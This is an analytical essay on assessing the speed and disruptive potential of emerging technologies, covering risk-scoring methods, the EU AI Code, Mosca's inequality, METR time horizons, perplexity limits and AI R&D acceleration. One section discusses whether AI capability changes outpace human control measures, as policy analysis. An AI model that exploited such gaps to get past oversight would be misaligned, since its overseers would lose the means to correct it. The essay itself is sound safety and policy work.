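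Such errors are especially problematic when the likelier risks tend to be mild and the unlikely ones severe. Cox found that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Emerging technologies often fit this pattern, because minor failures are common and the catastrophes people fear most are thought to be rare. Adding a third coarse score for velocity does not fix this problem.

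Defenders of scoring reply that the numbers are only a starting point for discussion. Curtis and Carey describe ratings as labels unsuitable for calculation, although they note that some organisations multiply them to get a preliminary ranking. Curtis and Carey prefer workshops to surveys because people from different departments can share what they know about a risk.

This is a reasonable defence if managers discuss every risk on the list, but it is weaker when the scores determine which risks they discuss. In Curtis and Carey's example, 12 of the 60 risks fall in the top band and those 12 go to the board, so a scoring error could keep a serious risk off the agenda. The example also includes ratings such as 4.8 and 3.7, which look like averages and are hard to reconcile with the idea that the numbers are only labels.

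Managers can learn more from trying several formulas and seeing which risks change rank than from the total scores. If risk A ranks above risk B only when velocity gets more weight, they need to discuss how fast A would arrive and whether they could respond in time.

### Velocity in the EU's AI code

The European Union uses velocity to help identify serious AI risks but does not score it. Developers can choose to follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission explains that the act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

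The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, separates the essential characteristics of a systemic risk from contributing ones. The essential characteristics are that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. High velocity is only a contributing characteristic, so a slow risk can still be systemic.

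A high-velocity risk "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations". A compounding or cascading risk "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". The Code also lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, because the changes are lasting or because putting them right would take extraordinary effort, resources or time. The other three contributing characteristics are that a risk increases with a model's capabilities, that it increases with the model's reach, and that a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

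The Code's phrase "outpacing mitigations" ties velocity to the speed of the response, though the Code doesn't specify how many hours or days count as rapid. A harm that spreads within a week could outpace a fix that takes a month but not one that takes an hour. This relative measure is more useful than an absolute scale, provided developers say how long their mitigations would take. Listing irreversibility separately also makes sense, because a late response can still repair some fast harms.

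Developers who sign the Code also divide a systemic risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The estimate covers the time until a possible trigger, while "high velocity" refers to what happens once the risk starts to materialise.

Parkin's idea of control velocity is relevant here because rules can go out of date. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter, which they wrote for about 5 to 15 companies, noted that this threshold covered a handful of models when the act passed but could cover hundreds within a few years.

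The chairs recommended regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. That may be enough for general principles, but it is too slow for thresholds and technical tests. The UK's timetable for reviewing chronic risks is also too slow.

### Measuring speed against response time

Whether a risk is manageable depends on whether the response can arrive before the harm, so velocity alone can make the wrong risk look harder to manage. A car crash is over before the driver can react, but an airbag can still inflate in time. Floods that will arrive in 20 years are a much slower risk, but a sea wall that takes 30 years to plan and build will not be ready for them.

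Comparing the two times also shows where an improvement would help. Suppose criminals typically exploit a new software flaw five days after it becomes public. A company takes one day to notice the flaw, two to decide what to do and ten to install the fix. The response takes 13 days, so the company is exposed for eight. If it cuts installation to four days, it is exposed for only two. The risk's velocity score would stay the same, because criminals would still take five days to exploit the flaw.

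Curtis and Carey come close to making this comparison. They want managers to ask how fast a risk could arise and how fast the company could respond, but they score the ability to respond as part of the company's vulnerability, using signs such as contingency plans and rehearsals. A company could have a well-rehearsed plan that takes three weeks to carry out, which is too slow for a risk that arrives in three days. Some organisations in the field covered by the NC State survey subtract a preparedness score from the total, but that doesn't compare response time with the risk's speed either.

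The main difficulty is estimating response time, especially when the response requires a new law or an international agreement. It can also shorten in an emergency. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists identifying the virus. An assessor can therefore give a range, from the time an emergency response would take to the time an ordinary one would. Leaving response time out would be worse, because people would then have to guess whether a "fast" risk is too fast to respond to in time.

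### The timing inequality for AI

A paper from October 2026 applies the comparison to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a possible mismatch:

τ_AI < τ_response

Here τ_AI is the typical time between significant changes in capability reaching deployment, and τ_response is the time needed to assess those changes and respond adequately. If such changes arrive every three months and a response takes nine months, three newer versions will have come out by the time a safeguard designed for one version is ready.

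It is tempting to conclude that AI must be getting further and further ahead of its safeguards, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this doesn't follow. They define the gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them as

G = C_AI − C_control

The gap between capabilities and control widens only if capabilities grow faster. The timing inequality compares how long changes and responses take, but not how large they are.

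Suppose a new version comes out every three months and adds 1 unit of capability, while each response takes nine months and adds 4 units of control. After nine months, capability has risen by 3 units and control by 4, so the gap has narrowed even though the response was slow. But if a new version comes out once a year and adds 10 units of capability, and developers respond to each one within six months with only 3 units of control, the gap grows by 7 units a year despite the quick response.

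Existing safeguards may also cover a change before anyone responds to it. A system with read-only access to a database can't directly alter the records, however capable its next version is. Developers can also postpone a release until the safeguards are ready. A widening gap may not be dangerous if the initial safety margin was large, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that capability and control have no common scale, so nobody can yet calculate G for a real system.

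Checking the timing inequality is still useful because it affects which safeguards are likely to work. If new versions arrive faster than anyone can study them, safeguards that rely on detailed knowledge of the current version will often be out of date. Limits on what a system can access should hold up better. So should a firm rule against releasing untested versions, because it delays each release until people have had time to respond.

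### Mosca's inequality and quantum code-breaking

Sometimes people have to respond long before a triggering event. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and store them until such a computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation has a problem:

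x + y > z

In this inequality, x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long it will take to switch to encryption that resists quantum computers, and z is the time until a quantum computer can break the current encryption.

Suppose the information must stay secret for 10 years, the switch will take 7 and the quantum computer will arrive in 15. The first two add up to 17 years, which is more than 15. A message sent in year 7, just before the switch is complete, must stay secret until year 17, but a spy could read it in year 15. Every message sent between year 5 and the end of the switch has the same problem. To avoid it, the organisation would have to finish within z − x = 5 years, so it should have started the seven-year switch two years ago.

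The answer depends heavily on the type of information. A payment card number that expires in a year gives 1 + 7 = 8, so there is still time. A diplomatic message that must stay secret for 30 years is at risk even if the switch happens tomorrow, because spies may already have copied it. Switching sooner would protect only messages sent after the switch.

The arrival date is the least certain of the three numbers, and expert estimates vary. If 15 years is the median estimate, there is an even chance that the computer will arrive sooner. An organisation with sensitive data would do better to plan around an earlier date, such as the date by which it thinks the computer has a 10% chance of arriving.

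Mosca's test supports a stronger conclusion than the timing inequality for AI because it compares a deadline for particular information with the time needed to meet it. If the estimates are right and x + y is greater than z, some messages will become readable while they still need to be secret. A velocity score would be much less useful. An assessor would rate quantum code-breaking as slow if they measured the time until the computer arrives and fast if they measured from its first use, but neither score would show that the organisation is two years late. The harm could also go unnoticed for years, since a spy who reads an old message has no reason to tell anyone.

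### What speed implies for action

Responding early to a fast-moving technology means acting when people know least about it. The British academic David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it fairly cheaply but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British inquiry into motor cars, which identified dust from untarred roads as the most serious problem.

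Faster adoption makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because a technology can become entrenched before its harms are visible. Governments can sometimes still control an entrenched technology. For example, they agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after industry had relied on them for decades. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later.

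Slowing a technology down is useful only if people use the time to learn or prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), two economists at MIT, build a mathematical model of this problem in *Technology Speed Limits*. In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. A firm decides how far to scale it up in each period and can never scale it back down. People can learn what the technology does from its wider use, and some effects also become clear with time.

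An example with made-up numbers shows why the source of learning matters. Suppose a technology has a 75% chance of being good. Full-scale use is worth 10 to society each year if the technology is good and −20 if it is bad. Quarter-scale use is worth a quarter as much in either case. The example lasts two years, and after the first year society expands the technology if that seems worthwhile. The table gives the expected total value of each plan.

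| Use in the first year | If a year's wait reveals the truth | If only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Quarter scale | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| None | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Waiting is the best plan if a year is enough to reveal the truth, but it is the worst if people can learn only through use, in which case a limited trial is best. Full-scale use comes out at 5 in both cases, because people learn of the harm too late to withdraw the technology. A firm that bore only a quarter of the harm would still prefer to start at full scale, because it would expect to gain 12.5 that way, compared with 7.5 from waiting.

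A regulator therefore has reason to restrain the firm, but may not know what the firm has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how far it would itself scale the technology, given what it knows, and caps the firm at that level for the current period. The firm pays nothing below the cap and can't exceed it. The regulator adjusts the cap as new evidence comes in.

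The main result is that this policy gives society the best worst-case outcome across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than the path the regulator would have chosen. A firm that knows more may go slower than the cap. Because the model assumes that the firm is more willing to take risks than society, anything worrying enough to slow the firm down is also a good reason for society to want less of the technology.

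Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other policy both offers the same guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. The results still hold if people can make a bad technology safe over time, for example through safety research or new laws, as long as this is no easier at larger scales. A slower pace then gives people time to finish the safeguards as well as to learn.

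The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the firm may bear less of the harm than society does, but never profits from a technology that is bad for society. That could describe a reckless developer but not a cigarette company, which can make money from a harmful product for decades. The model also has only one firm, so it can't show what would happen if a limit in one country moved development to another. Finally, real technologies are often partly reversible, and the more easily people can withdraw one, the weaker the case for a strict limit.

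Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They don't argue that governments should impose a speed limit on AI now. Their point about learning by doing is fair, but in their own model a run of good results doesn't guarantee that the next increase in scale will be safe.

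They leave open where the limit should be, who should decide and how to enforce it. A regulator would also have to choose what to limit, since the computing power behind a technology, its abilities and its number of users can grow at different speeds.

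## Measuring how fast technologies improve and spread

Analysts often express the speed of a technology as a doubling time, the time one of its properties takes to double. Most technologies take years to double in performance. The length of task that AI models can complete is doubling in under four months, but doubling times for other measures of AI are very different. A technology can also improve much faster than it spreads, which matters because some harms appear only with millions of users and others need only a few.

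### Doubling times

If a quantity grows by the same proportion *r* each year, its size after *t* years and its doubling time *d* are

Q(t) = Q₀ × (1 + r)ᵗ

d = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r)

At 25% growth a year, the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.223, or about 3.1 years. A doubling time converts to annual growth through the number of doublings in a year. Something that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.33 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^3.33, or about ten, each year.

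| Growth in a year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 1.3 times |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 3.1 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 32 times |
| 900% (tenfold) | 3.6 months | 100,000 times |

Researchers often use a continuous rate *k* instead of an annually compounded one, where Q(t) = Q₀eᵏᵗ and the doubling time is d = ln 2 ÷ k. The two conventions give similar results at low rates but not at high ones. For example, growth of 200% a year means tripling with annual compounding but growing more than sevenfold with continuous compounding.

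### How well past trends predict improvement

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Costs fell at widely varying speeds. Transistor costs halved about every 1.4 years, while solar panel costs took about seven years to halve.

They tested how far such trends can be trusted by "hindcasting". For each technology, they pretended to be in some past year, calculated the average change over the previous five years, projected it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the projection with what happened. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts.

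In their model, random shocks push costs off the trend, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster uses *m* years of past changes to look τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured against the technology's usual yearly variation, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ reflects the accumulating shocks, and τ²/m reflects the chance that the trend was misjudged. With five years of data, the formula gives a squared error of 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for one ten years ahead, so the typical error is five times as large at ten years. Real squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years, but they grew with the length of the forecast much as it predicts.

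Faster technologies, which assessors most want to forecast, also tended to be less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at a continuous rate of 84% a year, which halves it about every ten months, but the usual yearly variation was almost as large as the trend. The cost might hardly change one year and fall by 80% in another.

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Their results are good evidence for extending an established trend, but they don't help an assessor judge whether a new technology will develop one.

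Some forecasters predict a technology's costs from cumulative production instead of time, an idea known as Wright's law. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), this method was only slightly more accurate than a simple time trend, and the two usually erred in the same direction. The distinction still matters for policy, because limiting production would slow improvement if production drives it, but not if improvement depends only on time.

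### Improvement rates from patents

Long cost records exist for only a few technologies, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents instead. It sorts about 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technology domains, using the overlaps between two official classification systems.

They then measured how central each domain's patents are in the network of patent citations. A patent is central if it often lies on the chains of citations that link earlier inventions to later ones. Domains with central patents tend to improve faster, possibly because they borrow more from advances elsewhere. To turn centrality into a yearly rate, Singh and colleagues fitted a formula to 30 technologies with measured performance records. Leaving out a statistical correction, it is

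K = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

where X is a domain's average centrality on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising X from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the estimated rate from about 15% to 29% a year, so a modest error in centrality can produce a large error in speed.

The table gives some of their estimates, with doubling times calculated by treating the rates as continuous.

| Technology domain | Estimated improvement a year | Doubling time |
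|---|---|---|
| Managing client-server networks | 228.8% | 3.6 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
| Average of all domains | 19.2% | 3.6 years |
| Non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.2 years |
| Enzyme reactions for making, detecting or copying biological molecules | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 1.9% | 36 years |

About 83% of technology domains improve by less than 25% a year, and the 20 fastest all involve software. This is good evidence that rapid improvement is unusual, but the highest rates are the least certain. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has measured long-run performance in software, so those rates are estimated using a formula fitted to better-measured technologies.

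The study's estimate for biology is 5.6% a year, while Farmer and Lafond measured 84% for DNA sequencing. The biology domain contains some 59,000 patents on many techniques, so the average can hide a breakthrough in one of them. The patents also end in 2015, before today's large language models, so the study can't show how fast current AI is improving.

### AI, DNA and quantum computing side by side

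METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the task time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's researchers give models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people on the same tasks. They then fit a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and use it to find the model's time horizon.

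*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures alone imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, but this is only a rough check because the tasks changed.

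The other technologies have no equivalent of a task time horizon, so the closest comparison uses whatever people track in each field.

| Technology | Indicator | Pace | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Task time horizon | Doubles about every 3.6 months | Judgement, high reliability, messy workplaces |
| DNA sequencing | Cost of reading a human genome | Halved about every ten months in Farmer and Lafond's data, then about every four years from 2015 to 2022 | Working out what the genome means |
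| DNA synthesis | Price per "letter" of a made-to-order gene | From several dollars in the early 2000s to under ten cents by the late 2010s | Design, laboratory skill, checks on customers |
| Quantum computing | Error rate of a logical qubit | Roughly halved with each step up in size in a 2024 Google experiment | Number of logical qubits, speed, better algorithms |

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. Such an error wouldn't affect the trend, because multiplying every horizon by the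 same number doesn't change how fast they grow. The trend would be affected if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

More basically, these tasks may not resemble ordinary work. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

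*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on another index into METR-style horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, gaps that large are a good reason not to take "27 hours" to mean that a model can replace someone for three working days.

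How fast the cost of DNA sequencing has fallen depends on the period measured. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of a genome at about $100 million in 2001, under $1,500 by late 2015 and about $500 in 2022. Someone who extended the 2001–2015 trend would have expected a genome to cost a few dollars by 2022. The cost of DNA synthesis is a more relevant indicator for engineered viruses, but cheaper DNA is of little help to an attacker who lacks the skill to assemble a virus.

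Quantum computing doesn't yet have a meaningful doubling time. Its basic units, qubits, make frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. Google's 2024 experiment showed that a larger group of qubits can make fewer errors than a smaller one, but it didn't measure how quickly the technology improves from year to year. Tracking hardware alone would also miss improvements in the methods for using it. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million physical qubits. By 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, had cut the estimate to under a million by improving the method.

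### Compute and algorithms

The UK Government figure mentioned earlier, that training compute doubles every three to four months, comes from a 2023 source and resembles a trend OpenAI described for 2012 to 2018. At that pace, the number of calculations used to train a model would increase 8- to 16-fold each year.

Recent models don't fit a trend of training compute doubling every four months. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Three years of that growth would bring the figure to about 10²⁸. But Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

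Kaplan argues that recent gains in capability have come mainly from better algorithms, although compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use compute to run experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the two contributions are hard to separate. Better algorithms can make a model much more capable without it crossing a compute threshold, such as the one in the EU's AI Act.

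### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that captures improvements in algorithms as well as compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability a model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next, then over N of them

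perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki hopes companies can use the measure to pace AI development, by agreeing on limits and not crossing each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models, tested on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity is now falling by about 14% a year. Time horizons are growing roughly tenfold a year over the same period. The perplexity figure makes progress sound much slower than the time-horizon figure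 does, but neither is wrong, and no agreed formula converts one into the other.

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's figures in return, but has three objections to using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. It is also easy to game, and a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

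Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* roughly tests the first objection using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as among the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since developers under a cap would put more effort into improving everything else.

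There is still a reasonable case for tracking perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity seems more useful as one of several warning signs than as the only limit.

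### Acceleration

Speed is different from acceleration, which means that a capability's doubling time is getting shorter. A capability that doubles every six months is improving quickly, but a planner can allow for that as long as the doubling time stays the same. At that rate, it grows 16-fold over two years. If it starts doubling every three months in the second year, it grows 64-fold, and a plan based on the first year would underestimate the growth by a factor of four.

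The best evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

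Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

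METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, because it helps researchers build the next models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Such feedback worries risk assessors more than a one-off jump, since each improvement could bring the next one sooner.

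The evidence has two important weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the details that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Also, an index of test scores has no natural unit, so the same models might show more acceleration, or none, if its designers had spaced the top of the scale differently.

It also matters which tasks go into the index. Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier acceleration in its own capability index, of about 90% starting in April 2024. But when it looked more closely at several measures, it found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. AI progress has very probably accelerated on such tasks, but there is much less evidence that it has accelerated on other kinds of work.

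Measuring acceleration also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July but came out on 5 November, almost four months later. That is about as long as time horizons take to double. METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

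### From improvement to adoption

A technology can improve for decades before most people use it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies sooner. This lag ends when a country starts using the technology, so widespread use can take much longer. Comin and Mestieri later found that the difference in adoption lags between rich and poor countries had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had grown.

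*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates advances in AI methods from the products built on them, and both from adoption. People and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new tool, which limits the speed of adoption even when models improve. American factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further.

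Counting users can overstate how much a technology is used. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but by one estimate it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

AI can spread without new factories or cables because people can use it on phones and computers they already own. In the Banque de France survey described earlier, most firms with at least 20 employees were already using generative AI little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. By Comin and Hobijn's measure, the lag in France was close to zero. But the firms used it mainly in support functions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Firms have adopted AI very quickly but are slower to reorganise work around it.

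METR's findings at Anthropic are a bigger challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. AI can speed up its own development once a few companies reorganise their research around it, even if hospitals and law firms take decades to do the same. Slow diffusion then delays AI's transformation of the economy, but it doesn't limit how capable the leading models become. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that Anthropic's gains are on well-specified tasks and that capable models still have to be shown to work in the real world. That is a good argument about jobs and productivity, but it is much less reassuring about harms that don't depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI.

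### Which harms need many users

Some harms grow with adoption. AI can't put large numbers of people out of work until many employers use it, and a country can't come to depend on AI in its hospitals until they install it. Adoption data are a better guide to the timing of these harms than test scores, and slow adoption gives governments time to respond.

Other harms need only a few capable users. One group could release an engineered virus, and one government with a powerful quantum computer could read other countries' messages. People can be harmed without adopting the new technology, because they can catch a disease or because they adopted vulnerable encryption years ago. The risk of these harms begins when the first dangerous user gets access, which may be long before business surveys detect the technology.

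The number of users still affects the odds. Suppose one user in a million would try to cause a disaster and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of *n* users would try is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The chance is 0.1% with 1,000 users, 63% with a million, and almost 100% with ten million. A company can therefore reduce the danger by first giving a new model to a small group of vetted users. Slow adoption by businesses would not have the same effect, because ten million people can try a chatbot long before most firms work out how to use it.

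## What makes a technology disruptive and how that is rated

Disruptive potential is harder to rate than speed, partly because people use "disruptive" to describe at least three things: a cheap product that displaces established ones, the cause of any large and sudden change, or a threat to systems that people depend on. Assessors mostly rate disruptive potential with checklists and surveys. The best-known formula, the CD index, measures how past papers and patents changed what later researchers cited, so it can't rate a future risk.

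### Three senses of the word

According to the textbook chapter *Disruptive Innovation*, Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, coined the term "disruptive technologies" in a 1995 article with Joseph Bower. In their sense, a disruptive product is at first worse than its rivals in the ways most customers care about, but cheaper or more convenient. It sells to people whom established firms neglect, and its makers improve it until those firms' main customers switch too.

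Christensen's best-known case is the disk drive. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held about 10 megabytes, while the 8-inch drives in minicomputers held about 60 and found data roughly five times as fast. But the smaller drive cost about $2,000 instead of $3,000 and fit in a desktop computer. Within a few years it was good enough for minicomputers too, and the makers of 8-inch drives lost their market, though few people outside the computer industry would have noticed.

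Governments usually define the term more loosely. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a disruptive technology as an innovative one that "triggers sudden and unexpected effects". Uber fits this definition. New York taxi licences sold for about $1 million in 2014 but for under $200,000 a few years later. Yet Christensen argued that Uber was not disruptive in the original sense, because it began with ordinary taxi customers and a service that many of them already preferred.

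The word "unexpected" makes the committee's definition depend on what the observer expected. Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break common encryption. If one does so in the year most experts predicted, the effects could be enormous without being unexpected.

Disruption can also mean that power, transport or hospitals stop working. In July 2024, a faulty update to security software from the company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital operations. The software was an established product and was not displacing anything, so it was disruptive only in this sense.

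An index of "disruption risk" may have little to do with public safety. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) uses the phrase for the competitive danger a firm faces if it adopts AI too slowly. A bank with a high score might lose customers to rivals without anyone being hurt.

### What assessors look for

There is no standard checklist for disruptive potential, but six questions cover most of what assessors want to know.

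| Criterion | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | How many sectors would feel the effects? | Banks, farms and hospitals can all use AI |
| Severity | How bad is the worst plausible outcome? | A new virus could kill millions |
| Irreversibility | Could people undo the damage? | Modified weeds keep reproducing after release |
| Ease of access | How much money, skill and equipment does it take? | Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot |
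| Substitutes | Is there another way to get the same result? | Other encryption can replace a broken kind |
| Effect on other technologies | Does it speed them up? | Faster DNA copying helped all of genetics |

Substitutes can lower a rating for two reasons. If attackers could get the same result with older tools, a new technology adds little danger, and restricting it would achieve little. If the public has a replacement for whatever the technology breaks, the damage is easier to contain. An assessor should say which kind they mean.

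Access varies a lot between the technologies on most watch lists. The National Research Council noted that software development needs almost no infrastructure beyond ordinary computers, while biotechnology generally needs expensive laboratory equipment. That gap may be closing, as the OECD reports that researchers increasingly combine synthetic biology (the redesign of living systems) with AI and robotics, which makes it faster and more accessible. An access rating for synthetic biology therefore depends partly on progress in AI.

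Averaging the six answers would be a mistake, because a technology that is narrow, expensive and easy to replace could still have a catastrophic worst case that the average would hide.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists have a stricter concept, "general-purpose technology", for the broadest technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s. Bresnahan later defined it as a technology that is widely used, can keep improving, and enables innovation in the sectors that apply it.

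The conditions matter together because they create a feedback loop. Inventors show that the technology works, other industries build new products on it, and those products create demand for a better version. Electricity was first used for street lighting and railways. Washing machines, refrigerators and reorganised factories came later and raised productivity the most.

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, tested 21 emerging technologies against all the conditions for being general-purpose, a label many people apply simply because a technology attracts wide interest. They used job advertisements from 2010 to 2019, reasoning that firms hire people with a skill before the results show up in patents. They measured how widely firms used each technology by how evenly its job ads were spread across industries. As signs of ongoing improvement,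 they used the number of research jobs and their share of all the technology's ads. They treated an even spread of research jobs across industries as a sign that many industries were inventing new uses.

They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use to measure inequality. Suppose there are four industries and 100 job ads. The coefficient is 0 if each industry has 25 ads, 0.45 if one has 70 and the others have 10 each, and 0.75 if one industry has them all. A general-purpose technology should have a low coefficient.

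Machine learning and five related skills, including data science and language processing, consistently ranked at or near the top. Cloud computing and robotics also did fairly well on the research measures. Most of the others looked unlikely to become general-purpose in their current form. Quantum computing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR were on the list but not among the leaders.

Job-ad measures are better evidence than general enthusiasm, and they also helped predict later changes in patent-based measures. But the method only ranks technologies against each other. Nobody knows what score a general-purpose technology should get, and Goldfarb and colleagues warn that an early-stage technology such as quantum computing may still become one.

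The table applies the three conditions to the technologies as they stand in late 2026.

| Condition | AI | Engineered biology | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Yes, though often shallow | In some sectors | No |
| Ongoing improvement | Yes | Yes, but uneven | Yes, mostly in laboratories |
| New inventions in the sectors that use it | Yes | Yes, in those sectors | Little so far |

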